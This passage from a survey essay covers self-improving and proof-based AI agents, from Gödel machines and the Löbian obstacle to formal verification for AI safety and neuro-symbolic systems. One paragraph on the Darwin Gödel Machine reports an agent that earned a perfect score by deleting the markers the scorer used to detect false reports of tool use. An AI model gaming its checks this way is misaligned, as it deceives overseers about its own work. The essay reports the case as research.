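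Other studies looked for consistent preferences directly. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that a single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. That same year, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Hadfield-Menell showed that preferences measured this way can depend heavily on the format of the question. Answers to questions are also weaker evidence of a goal than actions are.

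For *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in January 2026, Alexander Hägele and colleagues ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the errors into a consistent part that recurred across runs and an erratic part that varied between them. An agent with a fixed but wrong objective should make mostly consistent errors, but the erratic share grew the longer the models reasoned and acted, and in several settings it was larger in more capable models. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks included science questions and coding problems with known answers, so the results are better evidence of how models fail at goals people have set than of whether a model would pursue a different goal given the opportunity.

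## Requiring proof before action, 2003 to 2026

McCarthy's advice taker acted on plans that it could prove would work. An agent that maximizes expected utility can also act on plans that might fail, and its designer can require it to prove first that the risk is worth taking. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, applied this requirement to a program that rewrites itself. The program may replace any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the replacement raises its expected reward. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how formulas can refer to themselves.

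### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

The machine runs for a lifetime of $T$ steps. Its usual objective is the expected sum of its rewards $r$ from now until the end:

$$u(s, Env) = E\Big[\sum_{\tau = \mathrm{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine and $Env$ is the state of its environment.

The initial program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any existing method, such as an ordinary reinforcement learner. The other searches for proofs, using axioms about:

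- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- costs and rewards, such as a penalty when a robot bumps into an obstacle;
- the environment, or at least a set of probability distributions that includes the true one;
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols;
- the machine's initial state, including the full text of its own program;
- the utility function.

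A rewrite then happens as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, and propose a replacement program, called `switchprog`.
2. A check looks at the last line of the proof. It must state that running `switchprog` at a certain time yields higher utility than not running it.
3. If that time has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and hands over control.
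4. `switchprog` may now overwrite everything, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

If the machine doesn't run `switchprog`, it keeps searching for something better, so the proof has to compare the replacement with everything the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is based on this comparison. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for an alternative, because the machine must prove this before it acts.

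In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8:00 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route. But it should be easy to prove that leaving now has a higher utility than planning further, without calculating either utility. The agent therefore sets out and settles the details on the way.

### What the axioms must already contain

As with any deduction, the result depends on true premises, but the theorem requires only that the axioms be consistent. If the shops close at 8:00 today, the agent can give the same proof and still find the doors locked.

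Asked whether formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world, Schmidhuber answered that one just has to add the standard axioms for probability. That helps if the designer has a set of possible distributions and doesn't know which is the true one, but not if the true one is missing from the set. The designer can enlarge the set, but the fewer possibilities the axioms exclude, the less the machine can prove about its future rewards.

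The machine handles observations better than a plain knowledge base. One instruction turns the current contents of memory, including sensor readings, into a theorem with a time attached, such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555". The theorem stays true as the world changes. But to infer anything about the present from an old observation, the machine needs axioms from the designer about how the environment changes.

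So does the objective, as in Russell's standard model. The machine may change its utility function only if the change is an improvement according to the old one.

Requiring proof also limits which improvements the machine can make. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass up some good rewrites. According to Rice's theorem, no general method can decide any nontrivial question about what programs compute. Schmidhuber replied that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a machine with a finite lifetime deals with a limited number of events.

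Time is a more practical limit. The searcher assigns each proof-writing program a probability and divides its time accordingly, so short programs get more. Schmidhuber proved that this search is as fast as the best such program, apart from a constant factor. But the factor can be enormous. If the language has ten instructions, a program of twenty instructions might have a probability of $10^{-20}$, so finding it could take about $10^{20}$ times as long as running it. The machine could speed up its own searcher, but it first has to find a proof that the change is worthwhile.

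### Tests in place of proofs

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible implementation of the Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the best-known system of this kind dropped the requirement for proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argued that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proven to help. For example, a new testing tool looks like an obvious improvement to a coding agent, but it may confuse an agent that works better with other tools. Their system instead makes the change and measures the result.

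It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model stays fixed while the code around it changes. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
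4. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agents had better editing tools, and made several attempts at a task before choosing one. Zhang and colleagues also tried these agents with different language models and on tests that had played no part in their development:

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
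|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (problems in real Python projects) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

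The gains carried over in every case, though only slightly from Polyglot to SWE-bench. Keeping weaker agents helped, since two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents. Progress was slower without the archive and soon tapered off when the original agent made all the changes.

Unlike a proof, a test score covers only the cases tried. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full set. One would expect such a drop after picking the highest of many noisy scores.

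A score can also measure the wrong thing. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for not falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect false reports. Requiring proof would not have prevented this, because a Gödel machine with that score as its utility function would also have removed the markers once it had proved that doing so raised the score.

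The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its archive or the way it selects parents. A successor, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that produces the improvements, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two others. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, which comes closer to Schmidhuber's comparison with everything that might follow. Live-SWE-Agent improves its own tools while working on a task.

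None of these systems requires a proof before acting, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that better measures of improvement alone cannot make their checks fully reliable. Its argument uses programs whose behavior depends on their own descriptions, a standard device in the theory of computation. The checks can be made fully reliable if the number of proposals is finite and each evaluation has a time limit. Real systems meet both conditions, but the guarantee then covers only what the time-limited evaluation can detect.

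### Why a prover cannot simply trust its successor

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher may have to rely on theorems that the new searcher has not found yet. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why this is difficult, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let $\mathrm{Prov}(X)$ mean that a formal system $\Sigma$ can prove the sentence $X$. One might expect $\Sigma$ to be able to prove $\mathrm{Prov}(X) \to X$ for every $X$, which would amount to proving that its own theorems are true. Löb's theorem, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, applies to any system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic:

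$$\text{if } \Sigma \vdash (\mathrm{Prov}(X) \to X), \text{ then } \Sigma \vdash X$$

In words, the system can prove "if $X$ is provable, then $X$ is true" only for sentences that it can prove anyway. If it could prove this for every sentence, including "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself: "if $L$ is provable, then $X$ is true". It assumes that the system can prove $\mathrm{Prov}(X) \to X$ and goes as follows:

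1. Suppose $L$ is provable. The system can then also prove that $L$ is provable, because it can check the proof. The two together imply $X$, so $X$ is provable.
2. The system can go through step 1 itself, so it proves "if $L$ is provable, then $X$ is provable".
3. By assumption, it also proves "if $X$ is provable, then $X$ is true". It can therefore prove "if $L$ is provable, then $X$ is true".
4. That sentence is $L$, so the system has proved $L$.
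5. It can now prove that $L$ is provable, and $X$ follows.

Now suppose that the delivery robot acts only after proving that the action is safe. It is about to install a faster version of its software, which follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. Before installing it, the old version must prove that whatever the new version does will be safe. It can prove that the new version will act only on a proof. But it must also be able to infer that an action is safe from the fact that the new version has proved it safe, without examining the action itself. Löb's theorem implies that it can't do this in general. The old version could work out all the proofs in advance, but then there would be no point in installing a faster one.

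Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it creates others like itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains the term and the problem of trust. As with a missing frame axiom, the prover rejects a plan that may be good, so the obstacle doesn't imply that the new version is unsafe.

There are several partial ways round it:

- **Weaker successors.** A system can prove that the theorems of a suitable weaker system are true. But each new version is then weaker than the last, and a robot that starts ten levels above basic arithmetic runs out after ten replacements.
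- **Successors that only think.** *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests forbidding the second agent to act, so that it serves only as a theorem-proving assistant.
- **Special sequences of agents.** Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed endless sequences in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.
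- **Different logics.** *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two that do not.
- **Probabilities.** Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

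*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a different problem, in which agents trust their future selves without a reason and put off a task forever because they can always do it later. It also notes that existing results covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that, like Simon's house seller, aim for a satisfactory outcome. Demski and colleagues have since sketched results for agents that maximize expected utility.

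Self-reference also limits what people can expect of a trustworthy machine. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can be all three. But a system fails this definition of AGI if there is even one problem that a person can solve and it cannot, so the result doesn't imply that a safe system would be noticeably less useful.

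### Prices for sentences nobody has proved

Newell's agent knew everything that followed from its knowledge. Standard probability theory assumes the same of a reasoner, an idealization called logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement can't be less probable than one that implies it, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated it.

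Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the laws of probability with a weaker requirement based on a market. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner sets a price for every sentence. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Traders are programs that take the prices as input and compute what to buy and sell, with a running time that grows no faster than some power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit the market.

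Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover confirms the sentence on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and every later share brings a certain profit of 50 cents. The price therefore has to rise. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, the trader can buy both for 90 cents, and one of them will be worth a dollar.

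The same argument works for digits of π that are too far along to calculate in time. If "this digit is a 7" keeps costing 5 cents, a trader can buy a share for one such digit after another. About one in ten will pay a dollar, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. If there is no quick way to predict the digits, the prices must approach 10 cents. When the prover eventually settles a digit, the price of that sentence goes to zero or to a dollar.

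Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run a logical inductor. Their algorithm combines all the traders into one firm, giving less money to those further down the list. On day $n$, it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, so the firm's total gain stays below one dollar. If any trader could make unlimited gains, the firm could too, so no trader can.

In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. The price of every provable sentence approaches $1, the price of every disprovable one approaches $0, and the rest end up in between. If a fast program generates a series of theorems that are hard to prove, a logical inductor eventually learns to price them near $1 long before their proofs are found. It also learns to trust its own future prices in most cases, a form of the trust that proof-based agents have trouble with.

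The algorithm has what Garrabrant and colleagues call "abysmal runtime", and they did not intend it for practical use. No program can calculate how long to wait before the price of a theorem gets close to a dollar. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any sentence is provable by waiting that long and checking the price, and no general method can decide that. A sentence with a low price today may therefore still be a theorem. The algorithm also doesn't choose which questions to think about, an ability Doyle had considered central to intelligence.

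Logical induction does not handle premises that go out of date. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines it so that each day's list of trusted sentences includes everything on the previous day's list. If someone put "Kim is in room 123" on the list, its price would approach a dollar and stay there even after Kim moved. The sentence would need a date, as the Gödel machine's observations have.

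### Guaranteed safe AI

Schmidhuber required proof that a change was useful. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of dangerous AI systems to supply proof, or at least a reliable bound on the probability of failure, that the system is safe. Their coauthors include Russell, Omohundro and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. The proposal has three components:

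- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which provides a proof or a numerical bound that people can check.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide such a guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely, but that record becomes weaker evidence of safety if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They write that one should assume distribution shift will occur over long periods, because powerful AI will itself create new situations.

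Suppose the delivery robot's specification is that it never runs into anyone. Nobody can predict exactly how people walk, so the world model could allow every path at up to two meters per second. The verifier then needs a proof that the robot stops in time whichever path a person takes. Such a proof would cover people who turn around suddenly, but not a child running at four meters per second. If the designer sets no limit on people's speed, there is probably no proof unless the robot stands still. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment of human behavior, called nondeterminism, because a model that predicted people accurately would be too complex to inspect.

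"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The lowest level has no explicit model, and the next uses a learned simulator that nobody can interpret. Higher up are models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked, and then models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. At the top, the specification must hold in every possible world, so no model is necessary. The paper also ranks specifications, from people's general impressions to a complete formal account of everything humans might want. Even "harm" is hard to define, because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person who follows it.

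A proof covers the model, so its value depends on how well the model fits the world. Dalrymple and colleagues put this in a formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps will really be safe with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

Errors accumulate here as they do in long chains of premises. With one step per second and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each, the probability that the guarantee still holds is 92% after a day and 7.5% after 30 days. The robot may do better, since not every error in the model leads to an accident. They therefore want the model to include the conditions under which it applies, which ordinary axioms lack, and they want people or programs to monitor it while the system runs.

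### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues gave three answers to this objection. The world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. An AI system could carry out a dangerous plan reliably only if the world were predictable enough to model. And every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit.

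The first answer works only for uncertainty that someone thought to include, as with the burglar alarm whose sensor wore out. The second overlooks that a planner needs to model only what its plan depends on, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could cause harm. The third is right and is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

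Andrew Dickson took the objection further in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions, which would be very hard to get. Dickson wrote that engineers had understood such limits for decades, and he was puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification had mostly dismissed them.

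Biology is the hardest case. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, compares one type of proposal to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and the proofs would also require quantum chemistry. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to observe.

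In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied to Dickson that past experience was a poor guide because the next decade would bring much more powerful adversaries and AI systems much better at mathematics. He also said that engineers should design systems they can prove safe. Engineers need to verify only the programs they choose to build, even though, as critics often point out, no method can verify every possible program.

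This is a good answer about software. For the physical world, Omohundro relied on the weaker argument that if a system is actually safe, then by Gödel's completeness theorem a proof of its safety exists. But the theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that are true in *all* models of the axioms. A robot may be safe in its building because the building has no stairs. If the axioms do not exclude stairs, no proof of the robot's safety exists.

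Designing for verification helps, but the work is slow even for computer chips. In 2023 engineers reported splitting up the problem of proving double-precision division correct so that a computer could complete the proof in 7.5 hours. For larger parts of a chip, designers still rely on simulation.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety research. The talk argues that developers who used only verified tools could not compete with those who used generally capable AI.

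### The British program changes course

The largest test of these ideas so far is a program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program had £59 million. Technical Area 1 was to build a language and a platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Technical Area 2 covered the machine learning needed to use them. According to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), ARIA invited bids in June 2025 for a single organization to lead the second phase of Technical Area 2, with a budget of £18 million.

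ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained on 28 November that Dalrymple had come to think it would probably end without a winner. Several generations of leading AI models had improved so quickly at software research that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without a dedicated team. ARIA moved its effort to Technical Area 1. The models' progress fits Omohundro's forecast about AI and mathematics, but it doesn't show that anyone can model the physical world well enough.

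In 2026 Nora Ammann took over as director. She writes in the program's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the program originally planned to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in areas where safety is critical. The program now concentrates on applications, and ARIA expected the first to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help write proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. According to ARIA, the projects' targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

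In these areas, a model can match what it describes very closely, because a program's text largely determines what the program does. A proof about an Android phone's code still assumes that the processor works as documented and that the specification covers the attacks that matter, but it doesn't need a theory of human cells or a premise about where Kim is.

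## Logic combined with learned models, 2019 to 2026

Unlike a proof about a phone's software, a delivery robot's plan needs a premise about where Kim is, and sooner or later Kim moves and the premise becomes false. In February 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a program called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) to build agents that notice such changes and recover from them. In its announcement, DARPA (2019) wrote that AI excelled at games with rigid rules, such as chess and Go, but adapted poorly to an adversary's surprise actions, changing weather or unfamiliar terrain.

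### Changing the game without telling the player

In SAIL-ON, a novelty is a change that violates an assumption in an agent's model of the world. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists eight levels at which a novelty can occur: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Each level had easy, medium and hard versions.

One of the test games was Monopoly. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), the evaluators used a library of 45 to 50 novelties and kept the program that generated them secret so that no team could prepare for them. They measured how much an agent's share of wins changed after a novelty. The agent also had to signal when it was confident that something had changed.

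*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one team's agent performed in trials of 100 games against three simple opponents. The evaluators introduced a novelty in one game and kept it for the rest of the trial.

| Novelty | Detection accuracy | Games won | Games won by best rival team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| New class of thing, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
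| New class of thing, medium | 47% | 65% | 62% |
| New class of thing, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Changed attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Changed attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Changed attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Changed representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| Changed representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 51% |
| Changed representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

Detecting a novelty was quite separate from coping with it. The agent missed most of the harder changes in representation but won as often as before, presumably because they didn't affect its strategy. With the hardest new classes, it detected the change about half the time, but its win rate fell from 76% to 29%. A new class is an example of the vocabulary gap, since an agent that has detected something new on the board may still have no rule that mentions it.

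### How HYDRA found the false premise

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an agent can repair its own model. The system, HYDRA, plans in PDDL+, a language that, unlike STRIPS, can describe events and processes outside the agent's control, such as the flight of a ball.

In one of HYDRA's tasks, the agent pushes a cart in four directions to keep a pole on top of it upright. It works as follows:

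1. HYDRA makes a plan and simulates it, which gives a sequence of predicted states.
2. It carries out the plan and records the states that actually occur.
3. It computes how far the two sequences differ:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \gamma^{i}\,\lVert s_i^{\text{observed}} - s_i^{\text{predicted}} \rVert$$

4. If $C$ exceeds a threshold, it looks for a change to the model that would have predicted what happened. It raises or lowers numbers such as the cart's mass or the force of gravity in fixed steps, simulates the plan again each time, and prefers repairs with few steps.
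5. It makes its next plan with the repaired model.

The factor $\gamma$ is less than 1, so later states count for less. Small measurement errors accumulate over a run and would otherwise dominate the score.

Mohan and colleagues made the cart ten times heavier after seven episodes. The model gave its mass as 1 and the step size was 1, so the correct repair was to add 9. HYDRA found exactly that in one run they print, which brought the score down to 0.0068, below the threshold of 0.009. They compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair, and with a neural network that had learned the task by reinforcement learning:

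| Agent | Performance just after the change | Later performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without repair | about 40% | no recovery |
| HYDRA | about 40% | about 100%, in as few as 6 episodes |
| Network, no further learning | about 20% | no recovery |
| Network, still learning | about 20% | about 40% after 300 episodes |

The planners lost less at first because the rest of their equations were still true. HYDRA then recovered quickly because it had to correct only one of them. But the comparison favors HYDRA, since its designers had listed the fourteen numbers it could change, including the cart's mass, while the network had no such information.

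One episode is not always enough to identify which number in the model is wrong. After the experimenters quadrupled the force of each push, HYDRA sometimes chose a wrong repair that fitted the first episode, then corrected it when it did not fit later ones. In a version of the game Angry Birds, where the model was less accurate to begin with, HYDRA did not recover from stronger gravity until about the 28th episode.

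PLANEX corrected Shakey's record of where things were, but not its descriptions of what actions do. HYDRA corrects those too, and it can do so even when a change is helpful. In a task based on Minecraft, trees started to yield more logs than the model predicted. HYDRA updated the yield after one episode, although no plan had failed.

HYDRA had other monitors for changes that its predictions might miss. One compared the agent's score with the score that a neural network predicted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this monitor reached 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds, but only 0.54 when a new kind of bird appeared. A second monitor looked for unfamiliar objects. It classified the new orange bird as a familiar red one, so the agent reported nothing, although it could still play.

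The repairs in these experiments change numbers but cannot add an action or a precondition, and they assume one lasting change with a single cause. *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) gives a simple case that they would not cover. An agent has to walk along a row of cells and turn on a light at the end, but a door blocks the way, and its planning model does not include doors. The agent can open the door through a series of low-level movements, but it has no door-opening skill to use in a plan. One solution is to let reinforcement learning take over when the plan fails and return control to the planner once the agent is past the obstacle. The agent in *RAPid-Learn* (2022) also starts with a symbolic planning model and learns to recover from novelties.

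### Language-model agents in changed environments

Agents built on language models usually have no explicit planning model to repair. Their assumptions are implicit in their actions. For example, an agent that saves its results in a folder assumes the folder is writable, though it may never have written that down.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested what happens when an assumption behind a model's success becomes false. Their program, AGNI, starts from a record of a model completing a computer task. It identifies an assumption the solution relied on and changes the environment to make it false, for example by making a folder read-only, while leaving the instructions unchanged. AGNI keeps the new task only if the old solution fails, an adapted one works, and a strong model, GPT-5.5, succeeds at least once.

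Seven models then attempted both versions. The table shows their success rates on the easiest and hardest of the three sets of tasks:

| Model | Easiest set, original | Easiest set, changed | Hardest set, original | Hardest set, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
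| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 6.9% |
| **Average** | **84.1%** | **53.4%** | **56.2%** | **39.8%** |

Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. On the easiest set, GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 before the environment changed and much worse afterward.

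The weaker models often noticed that something had changed. On the easiest set, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker models more often retried the failed approach, much as PLANEX would repeat an action if nothing had updated its model. When Singh and colleagues stated the change in the instructions, the models regained 72% of the lost performance on average, so most of the loss came from having to discover and diagnose the false assumption. The rest came from being unable to work around it even when they knew about it.

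AGNI keeps only changes that break the original solution, so the averages do not show how much an ordinary software update would reduce performance. The selection also favors GPT-5.5, because a task was included only if that model had solved it once.

Training can improve performance on changed tasks. A small model, Qwen3-8B, initially scored 36% on the original tasks and 7% on the changed ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 8,000 unmodified tasks raised these scores to 57% and 11%. When half of the training tasks were changed versions of the other half, the model reached 60% and 29%. When it also had to label each action, for example as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, it reached 38% on the changed tasks.

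These agents work out what is wrong from error messages and by looking around, usually within a few extra steps, without being given a list of fourteen numbers that might change. They can therefore handle changes that HYDRA's designers would have had to foresee. But a computer often gives a written error message when, for example, a folder is read-only, while an agent moving through a corridor would get no such message about a wet floor.

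### Networks that supply the symbols

The delivery robot needs software that turns camera images into sentences. A neuro-symbolic system uses a neural network to turn input such as images into symbols, then applies logical rules to draw conclusions from them. *ClassicLogic* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) provides a set of puzzles for testing these systems, including sudoku grids made of handwritten digits. The network reads the digits, and the rules then determine the empty cells. If the network reads each digit correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it reads all 30 digits of a typical puzzle correctly 74% of the time. A misread digit often leaves the puzzle with no solution, which reveals that there is an error.

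Labeling every image by hand is tedious, so designers may train the network through the rules. DeepProbLog, a system that Robin Manhaeve and colleagues published in 2018, learned to read digits from pairs of images labeled only with their sum. The network gives each image a probability for each digit, and the probability of the sum $s$ is

$$P(s) = \sum_{a+b=s} P(a \mid \text{image}_1)\,P(b \mid \text{image}_2)$$

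Training adjusts the network to make the correct sums more probable. Since a sum of 0 can only come from 0 + 0, the network learns what a zero looks like from pairs with that sum. It then learns what a one looks like from pairs that sum to 1, and so on.

### Correct sums from the wrong digits

This works only if the training sums determine the digits. Suppose that they are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two determine how the network must read zeros and ones. But if it reads every 2 as some digit $x$, it still gets the other two sums right as long as it reads every 3 as $5 - x$ and every 4 as $6 - x$. With $x = 3$, this happens:

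| Images | Correct reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 (in training) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 2 + 4 (in training) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 3 + 4 (new) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 1 + 3 (new) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

Emanuele Marconato and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. The network scores perfectly in training but fails when familiar digits appear in new pairs, a covariate shift. The addition is always valid, so only someone who compares the symbols with the images can see that the premises are false.

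More examples of the same four sums would not help, because every $x$ from 0 to 5 satisfies all four. A single labeled picture of a 2 would determine $x$. Adding the sum 3 + 4 would also determine it, because the network computes that sum as $11 - 2x$, which equals 7 only if $x = 2$.

Marconato and colleagues also describe a self-driving car whose rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If the training data show only when to stop, the network may mistake pedestrians for red lights without ever making a wrong decision. If engineers then use that network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive into pedestrians.

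### Language models that write the premises

A language model can translate a text into logic and leave the deduction to a prover. Suppose the text is "Every parcel that arrives before noon goes out the same day. Kim's parcel arrived at ten." The model might write:

- `∀X same_day(X) ← parcel(X) ∧ before_noon(X)`
- `before_noon(p1)`

The prover finds no proof of `same_day(p1)` because the model omitted `parcel(p1)`, a fact too obvious in English to state separately.

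The prover's deductions are exact, so the mistakes are in its input. If a formula is ungrammatical, the prover rejects it and the model can try again. If a premise is missing, the prover cannot settle the question. If a formula is grammatical but has the wrong meaning, the prover correctly answers a different question, with no sign of the error.

In *LINC* (Olausson et al., 2023), GPT-4 translated text into formal logic and a prover drew the conclusions. This scored 26 percentage points higher than GPT-4 reasoning step by step in words on ProofWriter, a test with program-generated texts. The two methods did about equally well on FOLIO, which was written by people. One typical translation error was leaving out information that the text only implied, and texts written by people leave much more unstated.

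Newer systems reduce the errors by giving no answer when the result is uncertain. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Sam Bayless and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether statements follow from a company's written policies. The system translates each statement several times and compares the translations. It wrongly certified statements as valid less than 1% of the time, but this method has to leave some valid statements uncertified.

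*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a rule engine for use in government services. One prototype covers Denmark's 11-page Covid-19 guideline for people who had been near an infected person. The model only handles the conversation with the citizen, while the engine applies the guideline's rules, such as those that depend on whether the citizen lives with the infected person.

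They are also encoding a 21-page guideline on grants for students with disabilities. Under a rule on page 14, if an applicant doesn't send extra information the agency requests, the agency will decide without it, which often means a rejection. The engine represents sending the information as an open obligation with a deadline, so the system can warn an applicant who hasn't read the rule.

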